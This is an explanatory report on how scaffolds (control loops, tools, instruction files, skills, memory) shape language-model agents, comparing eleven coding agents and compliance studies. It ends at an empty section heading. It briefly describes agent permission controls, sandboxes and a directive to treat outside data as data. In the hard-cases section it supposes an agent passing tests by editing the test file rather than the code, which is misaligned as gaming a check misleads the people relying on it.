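# Scaffolding of AI systems: how layers of instructions, skills and knowledge change what a language model does, and what this means for safety

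## What scaffolding means

A scaffold is the software and text that surround a language model while it runs. It includes the program that calls the model, the tools that program can operate, the standing instructions it supplies and the notes it keeps between sessions. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine a model with a scaffold. Training the model is slow and expensive, and its weights (the numbers that training sets) normally stay fixed afterwards, but a developer or even a user can rewrite the scaffold in an afternoon. Because the scaffold determines what the model receives and what happens to its output, two products built on the same model can behave quite differently, and a safety test of the model alone may not describe either product well.

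### What a model does by itself

A large language model is a function that takes text and returns text, though many current models also accept images. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes the function as y = LM_m(c), where m is the model, c is the context (everything the model receives in one call) and y is the output. The model receives and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

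The maximum size of the context is called the context window. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, it covers all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, so unnecessary text can make responses worse even when the window is large.

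Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface through which developers call Claude directly is stateless. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so each request normally has to contain the whole conversation so far. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because a program sends it again with every request. The developer can also insert replies that the model never gave, and the model has no record of its own to check them against.

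The model also cannot act by itself, because it only outputs text, and text alone does not open a file or send a message. Developers address this with tool calls. The model outputs a structured request that names a function and its inputs, and a separate program runs the function and adds the result to the context for the next call to the model. The context often begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The bare model is the trained model called directly, with a prompt and nothing else around it.

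### One task, done twice

Suppose a programmer's tests are failing because of a fault in a file called auth.ts. If the programmer sends a bare model the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", the model does not have the file, so it can only give general advice, guess or ask to see the code. The programmer then pastes in the code and the error messages, receives a corrected version, saves it and runs the tests. If a test still fails, the programmer calls the model again with the new error and everything sent before.

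Anthropic uses the same request to illustrate the loop inside Claude Code. In the first turn, the model outputs a call to run the tests, and the program runs them and returns three failures. In the second, the model outputs calls to read auth.ts and its test file, and the program returns their contents. In the third, the model outputs calls to edit auth.ts and run the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth output is a short report that the bug is fixed. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

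In both cases, the model only took in text and produced text. With the bare model, the programmer fetched the files, applied the edit, ran the tests and judged whether to go on, but software did these steps for the agent. The control loop is the program that calls the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results and determines when to stop. An agent is a model together with a scaffold that lets it act over several steps. Small settings in the loop can change the outcome even when the model and the request stay the same. For example, Claude Code lets developers cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit.

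A layer is any separable part of a scaffold, and most agents add further layers. Three kinds consist mainly of text. A directive is a standing instruction that applies across tasks, such as a line in a project's AGENTS.md file that names the correct test command. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task seems to need it. A knowledge layer is a store of facts, notes or past experience from which the scaffold adds material to the context window. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes all three in Claude Code. Claude Code supplies the project's instruction file in every session. It shows the model short descriptions of the available skills and loads a skill's full text only when the skill is used. It also loads the opening of a memory file that the agent has written.

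### Where the word comes from

Psychologists borrowed "scaffolding" from the building trade. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) used it in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* to describe how a tutor helps a young child put together a wooden pyramid puzzle. The tutor takes over the parts the child cannot yet manage, so the child can concentrate on the rest and achieve something that "would be beyond his unassisted efforts".

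*The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) stresses that the tutor's main aim was to change the child's understanding rather than to get the puzzle finished. The child would then need less and less help with the same task, whereas a builder needs the same apparatus again for the next similar building. In a follow-up experiment that Stone describes, Wood and two other colleagues gave 32 three-year-olds different styles of help with a block tower, then compared how they did alone. Children whose tutor had adjusted the help to their latest success or failure did best, although nobody had measured the children's skill beforehand. Pea, a former doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory, remarks in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004) that it would seem strange for a parent to keep up the support once the child could manage alone.

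The AI sense of the word does not include this condition. An agent's weights usually stay the same while it works, so it loses whatever abilities the scaffold gave it if a developer removes the scaffold. Researchers therefore test agents with the scaffold in place, whereas Wood's team tested children after removing the support. In this respect, the AI sense is closer to the builder's sense than to the psychologist's.

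It is unclear whether the psychologists directly influenced the programmers. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, explains the AI term by comparison with the structures put up around a building, and calls its origin unclear. The one early use it names is the paper *PromptChainer*, about linking language-model prompts through visual programming. The word has lost precision in both fields. Pea was already complaining in 2004 that educational researchers had stretched it until its meaning was obscure, and AISafety.info introduces it as a "fuzzy term".

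In 2023, programs such as AutoGPT showed how little code it takes to put GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in a loop and give it a goal. "Scaffolded LLM" became a name for any program that chains several calls to a large language model to do more than one prompt can, whether or not the result acts as an agent. The name came with an analogy to the digital computer. The model is the processor, though it operates on text rather than bits. The context window is the working memory, an external database is the disk, tools are the device drivers, and the scaffold is the program. GPT-4's standard context window at the time held about 8,000 tokens, which in this analogy is comparable to the memory of a home computer from the early 1980s. The million-token windows of 2026 are more than a hundred times larger.

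Models and scaffolds are related much like processors and software. Processors are expensive to design and slow to change, while many people can write software for them and revise it daily. A context window also resembles a computer's memory, because it holds instructions and data in the same form. A sentence in a retrieved document and a sentence from the developer both arrive as tokens, and only convention and training mark one of them as a command.

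The comparison between a language model and a processor fails on reliability. A processor that adds two numbers returns the one correct result every time, whereas "Summarise this document" has many acceptable results and the model may return a different one on each call. A poor summary early in a chain also spoils the steps after it. Programmers can build many layers of abstraction on a chip because each operation underneath is dependable, but a scaffold is built on model calls that lack this reliability.

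The analogy also gives a reason to object to the word "scaffold". If the scaffold is the program, then the program is the system and the model is a subroutine it calls. People don't call a spreadsheet program a scaffold around the operating system's routine for opening files. AISafety.info comes close to this view when it rephrases its definition as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. The strength of the objection depends on the design. In a fixed pipeline that always retrieves documents, drafts an answer and formats it, the program determines the steps, and "subroutine" is a fair description of the model. In the auth.ts run, the program was a generic loop, and the model's output determined what to read, what to change and when to finish. Calling the model a subroutine there would hide most of what needs explaining. Still, the word "scaffold" makes the surrounding program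 sound incidental, which it seldom is.

### "Scaffold" and "harness"

By 2026 "harness" had become at least as common a word as "scaffolding". Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, follows the word from medieval armour to the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart, then to the "test harness" in which programmers run code under controlled conditions, and on to the suites that score models on benchmarks. Its use for agents keeps the image of the horse, which is strong but can't move a load until someone ties it to one. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, traces the popularity of the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series of engineering articles that Trivedy wrote early in 2026 for LangChain, a maker of agent software. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes "harness" as a recent name for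 scaffolding and cautions that the concept is still settling.

Some writers use "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the system that enables a model to act as an agent an "agent harness (or scaffold)", and adds that testing an agent means testing the harness and model together. Anthropic's product glossary distinguishes the harness from the model: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who measured how scaffolds affect performance and cost, also equate the terms. The components they list include tools, rules for what enters and leaves the context, memory, system prompts, skill documents, calls to other models, steps in which the model criticises its own work, and drawing several answers and keeping the most frequent one.

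Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes scaffolding from the harness. The company, which hosts open models and datasets, published it after one of its authors heard many explanations of the two terms at a large machine-learning conference, but no common one. The glossary defines scaffolding as what the model works from: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the reply format and what carries over between steps. The harness is the code that calls the model, handles tool calls and determines when to stop. In the auth.ts example, the description of the test-running tool would be scaffolding, and the program that ran the tests would be part of the harness. Hugging Face adds that the distinction matters most in training pipelines, and that in products such as Claude Code and Codex, "harness" means everything except the model.

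The split is hard to maintain once an agent is running. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, consider a similar division, in which the scaffold is what developers assemble beforehand and the harness is what executes it. They abandon it because the running program keeps reassembling and extending the scaffold. For example, a skill that loads halfway through a task consists of instructions, like the rest of the scaffold, but it is the harness's loop that adds it.

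Definitions also differ on whether text counts as scaffolding. AISafety.info's phrase is "code built up around an LLM", which, read literally, excludes an AGENTS.md file with no code in it. Gundlach and colleagues explicitly include contextual documents. Their definition is better for any question about behaviour, because adding one sentence to an instruction file can redirect an agent as surely as adding a function can.

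Macedo's definition is the strictest, requiring a system to meet four conditions at once. The system needs a loop in which each step depends on what the last one revealed, tools that can change something outside the model, selection of context by relevance and not just length, and at least one control, such as a cap on tool calls, that works regardless of what the model does. This is a useful test of whether something is a complete agent product, but it is too strict for safety purposes because it excludes fixed pipelines and single instruction files, which also change what the model does.

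In this report, a scaffold is everything around a model's weights at run time that shapes its inputs, actions or memory. In the notation above, it is whatever helps determine c and whatever acts on y. It includes text as well as code. It excludes the things the agent works on, just as Gertler and colleagues exclude the target environment, such as the codebase under repair. "Harness" in its agent sense means the same as "scaffold" and appears only in quotations and names. A configuration is one exact combination of model, control loop, tools, directives, skills, knowledge and settings.

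### Hard cases

The sentence "Let's think step by step" encourages a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. If a user types it, it is part of the prompt and the model is still bare. If a program attaches it to every question, it is a directive, and the program is about as thin as a scaffold can be. The model may receive exactly the same text either way, but in the second case the sentence belongs to the system rather than to one user's habits. A tester who adds it to every question has tested a system that other users may not have. Macedo would exclude this case because it has no loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* could include it, because the paper treats a single model call as the limiting case of an agent call.

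Even a direct call to a model can include text that the developer didn't write. On some Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's interface adds a note to each request giving the size of the context window, and updates the remaining allowance after every tool call. Under the definition above, this is a very small scaffold.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, is not scaffolding because it changes the model's weights. AISafety.info and Macedo make the same distinction. AISafety.info also excludes activation steering, a technique that alters the signals inside the network during a run. Steering happens at run time, as scaffolding does, but it isn't scaffolding because it changes the model's internals rather than its inputs.

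The line between model and scaffold is blurrier when a model is trained inside its own control loop. During reinforcement learning, a program can run the agent through many tasks, score the results and use the scores to update the weights. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while also adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. They suspect that this would give an advantage outsiders could not easily copy, though they do not think their data demonstrate it. Gertler and colleagues accept that such training makes the boundary less sharp, and recommend that any description of a scaffold also record the version of the model paired with it. The loop is still scaffold, and whatever the model has learned from it is in the weights, but the model is no longer neutral between scaffolds. Testing it in an unfamiliar one may therefore measure the mismatch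 as much as the model. This is also the one case that partly fits the psychologists' idea of scaffolding, because practice with the support leaves a lasting change in the learner.

The program that runs a benchmark, often called an "evaluation harness", is scaffold only where it supplies instructions and tools, because these shape the model's inputs and actions. The part that only grades finished work is not scaffold. Macedo argues that the harness's loop goes from task to task and records scores, while something else decides each step within a task. For example, SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, has a harness of this kind, and SWE-agent, one of the systems that researchers have measured on it, is a scaffold. Anthropic's definition has the evaluation harness supply instructions and tools as well as grades, so a harness in that sense is partly scaffold.

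A model can also write its own tools. Voyager, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft, wrote short scripts and kept them for later use. Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents now produce parts of their own scaffold code and configuration. The definition of scaffolding doesn't depend on who wrote the code. A script that an agent writes for a customer is a product and part of the environment, but it becomes a layer of the scaffold once the control loop offers it to the model as a tool.

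Some files are part of both the scaffold and the codebase the agent is working on. The test file in the auth.ts example belongs to the programmer's codebase, but if the control loop accepts the work only when the tests pass, it also helps determine when the agent stops. If the agent gets the tests to pass by editing that file instead of auth.ts, the code it was asked to repair, it has changed its own scaffold.

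## How tools and control loops extend a model

The repair of auth.ts followed the ReAct pattern, whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *ReAct* (2022), when most researchers studied the two separately. In a ReAct loop, the model outputs some reasoning along with its requests for actions, and both the reasoning and the results of the actions stay in the context for later calls. All eleven coding agents in *Harness Engineering* still use a version of this loop.

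### The loop, step by step

In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
context = system prompt + tool descriptions + task
repeat:
    if turns, cost or time exceed the limit: stop
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output has no tool call: return output
    for each tool call in output:
        result = run the tool (if it fails, result = error message)
        add result to context
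```

Early ReAct programs had to find the requested action in the model's ordinary text, but Hugging Face notes that current model interfaces return it as a separate object.

Small choices in this code have large effects. *Harness Engineering* includes a 90-line example agent that returns the error message when a tool call fails, so the model can respond to the failure in its next call. The agent cuts off each tool result at 25,000 characters, which stops one large file from filling the context window, and ends the run after 50 turns or $5 of model calls. Pi, one of the eleven agents, does not run any tool call from an output that hit the length limit, because a truncated command can still be valid. For example, a command to delete /project/build could be cut to one that deletes /project.

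Yao and colleagues gave their model three actions for answering questions using Wikipedia. "Search" returns the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" returns the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" submits an answer. A run on the question "How old was the architect of the Sydney Opera House when it opened?" might go as follows.

| Step | Reasoning in the output | Action | Result added to the context |
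|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the architect first. | search[Sydney Opera House] | Opening sentences, which name Jørn Utzon |
| 2 | The opening date is still missing. | lookup[formally opened] | A sentence with the date 20 October 1973 |
| 3 | Now find Utzon's date of birth. | search[Jørn Utzon] | Opening sentences, with the date 9 April 1918 |
| 4 | 1973 − 1918 = 55, and the birthday comes before October. | finish[55] | None, because the loop ends |

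Each call receives the question and every row above it. If c_t is the context at step t, y_t the model's output and o_t the result of the action, the next context is c_{t+1} = (c_t, y_t, o_t). Yao and colleagues treat reasoning as an action that changes the context but not the outside world, so it produces no result.

Resending the context at every step makes long runs expensive. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the context holds only 100,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the model has processed about five million in total. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which reuses earlier processing when the start of the context has not changed. Several of the eleven agents therefore keep the fixed parts of their prompts at the start.

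### What each part supplies

A bare model might answer the opera house question from its weights, since the building is famous, but its weights don't contain a file that a programmer edited this morning. Search and file-reading tools supply such current information. A Python interpreter supplies exact computation, whereas a model outputs the digits of a long sum token by token and can get one wrong. Editing and messaging tools let the system act on things outside the conversation.

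The loop adds feedback. A bare model can propose a fix, but only the returned test results show whether the fix worked. The growing context also preserves earlier steps within a run, and a program can keep them for longer by saving the context to disk. For example, OpenCode, another of the eleven agents, records unfinished work in its saved message log, so a run can resume after the program restarts.

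Yao and colleagues measured some of these effects with PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. On Fever, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, ReAct was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without actions and 58.9% for actions without reasoning. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from at least two passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone.

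"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" reports the causes of failure in a sample of 200 HotpotQA runs labelled by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model had no tools and none of the failures with ReAct, but access to Wikipedia mostly replaced these failures with other kinds. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% without tools, and one common error was to keep repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

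The written reasoning may not explain ReAct's early successes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined the method on AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks, and attributed the performance to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, affected the results. This is a serious objection to the original explanation, but a model still needs some loop to read a file or run a test.

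### How eleven coding agents differ

The eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* range from mini-SWE-agent, a research system with a core of about 100 lines of code, to Codex, which has about 1.1 million. The extra code mostly handles safety, recovery and the user interface, and mini-SWE-agent's reported benchmark scores are in the same range as those of much larger systems. The table compares seven of the agents, mostly in their July 2026 releases. The details for Claude Code come from a source snapshot that circulated in March 2026, so the current product may differ.

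| Agent | Built-in tools | When the context grows long | Controls on tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 1 (a command line) | Keeps everything | Step, cost and time limits; optional container |
| Pi | 7, with 4 on by default | Summarises when about 16,000 tokens remain | No built-in approval step |
| OpenCode | 17 | Summarises, but keeps the last two user turns word for word | Allows most actions inside the project; asks about outside paths |
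| Codex | 25–30 | Summarises at a set token limit | Written rules, hooks, a model that reviews risky actions, and an operating-system sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | 35+ | Summarises at 50% of the limit, but keeps the latest 30% | Four approval modes and a sandbox |
| Claude Code | 43 | Summarises within about 13,000 tokens of the usable limit | Hooks, an automatic classifier, then a question to the user; optional sandbox |
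| Hermes | 69 | Summarises at about 50% and starts a linked session | Pattern rules, some of which hold even with approvals off |

A command line can be the only tool a model needs, because it can do almost anything, including editing files. Specialised tools have typed inputs that the program can check, but their descriptions take up context. Claude Code therefore leaves some tools out of the initial prompt and gives the model a tool for finding them. OpenCode gives GPT models an editing tool that accepts patches, and gives other models one that replaces a given string.

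The permission systems differ even more. A sandbox is a restricted environment that blocks access to certain files or the network, whatever the model outputs. Codex has one for each major operating system. Codex can also ask a separate model session to review an action that would normally need the user's approval, and it refuses the action if the reviewer times out or returns a malformed verdict. Pi's documentation argues against a partial built-in sandbox because it "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

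Instructions can also describe controls that don't exist. OpenCode's description of its editing tool warns that an edit will fail unless the agent has read the file first, but *Harness Engineering* found no code that tracks whether it has. The warning may still change what the model does, but anyone who audited the system only by reading its prompts would wrongly conclude that the software enforces this rule.

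### Shortening old context

The simplest way to shorten a full context is to delete the oldest material. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which compares three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks, used this method when rerunning failed cases, dropping the oldest tool calls first once the context passed 200,000 tokens. Seven of the eleven coding agents instead ask a model to summarise the history when it reaches a threshold, a step developers call compaction. Claude Code removes images, has a model summarise the conversation, marks the boundary between the old history and the summary, and then restores up to five files.

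Compaction requires an extra model call and loses detail. The summary may omit a user's early remark that one folder is off limits, and the model then has no record of it. Mistral Vibe, another of the eleven, puts earlier user messages back next to the summary to reduce this risk. Pi and OpenCode give the model the previous summary to update, so that early decisions are less likely to disappear over repeated compactions. Hermes keeps the full old session on disk, where a search tool can find it.

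### Subagents and map-reduce

A subagent also saves space in the main agent's context window. The main agent hands over a subtask, and the subagent works through it in its own context window and returns only the answer. It might read forty files to find where a program checks passwords and send back one paragraph. It differs from an ordinary tool because it can run its own loop, with its own tool calls and sometimes further subagents. Nine of the eleven systems support subagents in some form, though Pi does so only through an extension.

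The main drawback of subagents is that they use more tokens. *Harness Engineering* cites Anthropic's account of how a research system with parallel subagents did much better than a single agent on internal tests but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Information also gets lost in both directions, because the subagent may not have the whole conversation and the main agent receives only the subagent's answer. Codex lets a subagent inherit either the full history or just the last few turns.

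Subagents need their own permission rules. In Claude Code, a background subagent can't ask the user a question, so the system automatically blocks any action that would require asking. In Hermes, a subagent can use only tools that its parent has, and by default it can't create more subagents.

Map-reduce applies the same idea to many similar pieces of work. The program splits a task into parts, a worker handles each part ("map"), and another step merges the answers ("reduce"). Codex has a tool that starts one subagent for every row of a spreadsheet and requires them all to answer in the same format. The workers run at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't make the work cheaper.

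Map-reduce works well when the parts are independent, as with 500 unrelated customer complaints. It works badly on a contract where page 3 defines a term that page 80 uses, because no worker has both pages. Anthropic has cautioned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does. The coding agents in *Harness Engineering* accordingly use parallel workers mostly to explore a codebase and less often to change it.

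### Several attempts at the same step

A scaffold can also make several attempts at the same problem and keep one. In majority voting, it samples several answers and returns the most common. Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains of reasoning per question, which raised HotpotQA accuracy from 29.4% to 33.4% but took about 21 times as much computation. They also used the vote to measure confidence. When no answer won at least half the votes, the program switched to ReAct and looked for evidence on Wikipedia. This combination matched the accuracy of 21-sample voting with only three to five samples.

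Voting helps only when a program can compare the answers and the correct answer is the most common one. If a model makes the same mistake most of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return the wrong answer.

Best-of-n sampling replaces the vote with a scorer, such as a test suite or another model, that picks one attempt. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of five is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A perfect scorer would reach that success rate, but one that chose at random would leave it at 30%.

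Triframe applies this idea to every action. It is a scaffold built by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Before each action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The program carries out only the highest-rated one. This is useful when an action is hard to undo, since the raters can reject a bad command before it runs. With one adviser, three actors and two raters, each action would take six model calls, compared with one in ReAct. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct.

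### Plans and self-critique

Some scaffolds put planning or review in a separate stage. Starace tested one design in which the model writes a plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. In another design, a planner divides the task, an actor does the parts, and a rater reviews progress and can ask for revisions. Triframe's raters instead choose between possible actions before any is taken.

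On the harder of two difficulty levels, both designs made fewer tool calls than ReAct and recovered more often from errors partway through a task. The comparison is imperfect because the ReAct version had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor.

Plans can also make an agent less flexible. METR describes a run in which Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, wrote a four-step plan and found at the last step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach.

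Self-critique works best when the critic has new evidence. Aider, another of the eleven coding agents, checks each edit for syntax errors and test failures and sends any problems back to the model, up to three times by default. Hermes instead checks when the agent tries to finish, and sends it back to continue if it has changed code and has no fresh evidence that the code works. The critic can also be a separate agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes a design for building applications over several hours in which planning, generation and evaluation each have their own agent. Every round of critique adds time and tokens, and a critic that only rereads the work may well repeat the original mistake.

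### How errors add up over many steps

Checks become more valuable as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and any error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If a check after every step catches half the errors, and the agent always repairs what the check catches, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 1% to 0.5% per step. The chance of success over 100 steps rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The agent can complete about 138 steps with even odds of success, up from 69.

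The placement of the check matters. Suppose the same check runs only at the end, catches half of the failed runs and triggers one complete retry for each. The chance of success is then 0.366 + (0.634 × 0.5 × 0.366), or about 48%, and almost a third of runs take twice as many steps. Early checks work better in this example because an error caught early requires repairing only one step rather than repeating all hundred.

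Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need for the task, its success rate falls exponentially with task length and so has a half-life. The task length it can manage with 80% reliability would then be about 0.32 times the length for 50% reliability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considers this close enough given the noise in the data, but calls the evidence only suggestive and leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of task.

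Real errors are often not independent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the agent misreads the task in 1% of runs and gets every step wrong, but makes no errors in the other 99%. Its average reliability per step is still 99%, but 99% of runs succeed, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Mixing easy and hard tasks has a similar but milder effect. Ord notes that the overall success rate then falls more slowly than an exponential curve. Errors can also cause further errors. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, for example, a useless search derailed the reasoning that followed.

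The calculation also assumes that uncaught errors are never corrected later, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice a failing test and go back. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that long. Ord suggests that people may be better than the agents METR measured at correcting earlier mistakes, though combining people of different abilities in one curve could produce the same pattern.

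Checks can also miss the same errors. Two independent checks that each catch half the errors would leave a quarter of them, which raises success over 100 steps to about 78%. If the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, success stays at 61%. A second review by the same model with the same context would probably miss more of the same errors than a test suite would.

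## Directives: what happens as standing instructions accumulate

A directive, or standing instruction, is text in the model's context that applies from one task to the next, such as "Always run the tests before finishing" in the system prompt or a file such as AGENTS.md. A developer can also build a check for this into the control loop, as Hermes does. A request such as "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" is not a directive, because it lapses when the task ends. Nor is a limit in code, such as a cap on turns, because it holds whatever the model outputs. For example, Claude Code's system prompt has a directive never to commit changes unless the user asks, while a Codex user can write a rule that makes the program refuse a particular git command.

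### How separate files become one text

An agent's directives usually come from several sources. The vendor writes the system prompt, the user may keep a personal instruction file, and the project has its own file, sometimes with more in its subfolders. The scaffold combines them all into one context.

Codex collects the AGENTS.md files from the project's root folder down to the folder where the agent is working, and concatenates them in that order. Suppose the root file specifies four-space indentation and the file in the frontend folder specifies two. The developer probably means the frontend file to override the root file, but Codex doesn't remove the root file's instruction, so the model receives both. According to *Harness Engineering*, precedence "holds only by position".

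Hermes searches a fixed list of file names and uses only the first match, which prevents contradictions between files but ignores the contents of the others. Claude Code combines organisation-wide, personal and project CLAUDE.md files. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports that Claude Code does not read AGENTS.md by default, so a project that uses both has to import one into the other. Mistral Vibe's system prompt ranks seven sources, from critical instructions down to outside data, which the model should treat only as data. This ranking is itself a directive, so it works only as far as the model follows it.

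### Why the files grow

Instruction files have become very common. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories that include one. The files in its own benchmark average 641 words, and the longest has about 2,000. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from real agent applications, are longer, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints.

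Much of this text exists because an agent once did something wrong and somebody wrote a rule against it. Comments in Hermes's source code cite the failures of particular models as the reason for blocks of its prompt. An earlier Mistral Vibe prompt opened with "CRITICAL: Users complain you are too verbose". Six of the eleven coding agents in *Harness Engineering* have nearly the same directive against doing more than the user asked, though their developers mostly wrote these directives independently.

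Adding a rule after a mistake takes a minute, but knowing when to delete one is much harder. McMillan points out that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, so a maintainer may not notice that a rule has stopped working or become unnecessary. Deleting the wrong line also carries some risk, since changing a single directive has caused public failures. Vendors do prune their prompts. Between April and July 2026, Mistral Vibe replaced its ban on commits with instructions for making them, and the prompts for Codex's newest models no longer mention commits. Most project maintainers probably don't have enough test runs to make such decisions confidently.

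### How compliance falls as rules accumulate

Studies of this problem report two rates that are easy to confuse. The per-instruction rate is the share of individual instructions that a model follows. The joint rate is the share of responses that follow every instruction. If each response follows 19 of 20 instructions, the per-instruction rate is 95% and the joint rate is zero.

In 2025, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words, each counted as one instruction. According to the summary in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), even the best models included only 68% of the words when given 500. For reasoning models such as o3, the share of words included was almost perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then fell quickly. It fell roughly linearly for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and exponentially for GPT-4o.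 When there were many instructions, the errors were mostly omissions rather than failed attempts.

Real system prompts mix rules of different kinds. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested three models on requests for advice with up to 20 rules at once. The rules came from a pool of 22 that a program could check, such as a word limit, a "Summary:" line or valid JSON (a strict data format). With one rule, all three models followed it about 96% of the time. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. The ranking depended on the task. On coding problems, GPT-5-mini reached 44% and nearly tied with Sonnet.

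These figures overstate the effect of the number of rules. Anand and Chattaraj drew the rules at random, and 15 of the 231 possible pairs contradict each other, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". A prompt with 20 of the 22 rules contains about 12 contradictory pairs on average. The JSON rule is incompatible with nine others, so a model that obeys it in a 20-rule prompt must break about eight others and would score better by ignoring it. Some compatible pairs also failed much more often than the two rules' separate rates would predict. For example, no response had both exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions". They estimate that about 12% of pairs behave this way, although their confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%.

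In Kutomanov's own experiment, each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so no rule contradicts another. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made 95% of the replacements correctly with 37 or 38 rules, but could handle only 18 or 19 rules at that accuracy when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace. This rate counts each replacement separately, so a rule that applies ten times counts ten times. The experiment suggests that the number of rules matters even when they are compatible, though it covers only one old model and a very artificial task.

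*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports the joint rate, the share of outputs that follow every rule, which is the relevant measure when any single violation makes the output unusable. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, such as an exact closing sentence and a fixed number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. By 80 rules, the joint rate was zero or close to it for every model.

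The calculation for errors over many steps also works for rules. If a model follows each rule independently with probability p, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all 10 rules in 93.8% of responses, which gives p = 0.938^(1/10), or about 99.4%. The table compares the rates predicted from this value for longer lists with the rates Eliav measured.

| Number of rules | Measured joint rate, Claude Sonnet 5 | pⁿ with p fixed at 99.4% | Value of p that would fit the measurement |
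|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77.4% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | 59.9% | below about 95% |

The measured rate falls much faster than pⁿ, so adding rules seems to reduce compliance with the others as well as creating more chances to fail. This happens even though the average rule gets easier as the list grows. The five fixed rules are the harder ones, and they make up half of the list at 10 rules but only a sixteenth at 80. The last column shows that a good per-instruction rate can hide a poor joint rate. At 40 rules, a model that follows each one 96.5% of the time still breaks at least one rule in three out of four responses.

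The joint rate, at which a model follows every instruction at once, depends heavily on the least reliable rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists how often GPT-4o followed each of 15 instructions on its own. The rates range from 100% for including a title to 62% for one kind of character count. Multiplying all 15 gives an expected joint rate of about 20%, but leaving out the three worst, which all involve counting characters or sentences, raises it to 53%. A maintainer may therefore gain more by removing a few rules the model is bad at, or moving them into a program that checks the output, than by shortening the file evenly.

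Measured compliance also depends on the scoring method. Kutomanov notes that in the same work, the rate of following all ten instructions was 66% when a judge model scored the responses and 21% when a program checked them. On the realistic instructions in *AGENTIF*, even the best model followed every constraint less than 30% of the time.

### Order, format and rewriting

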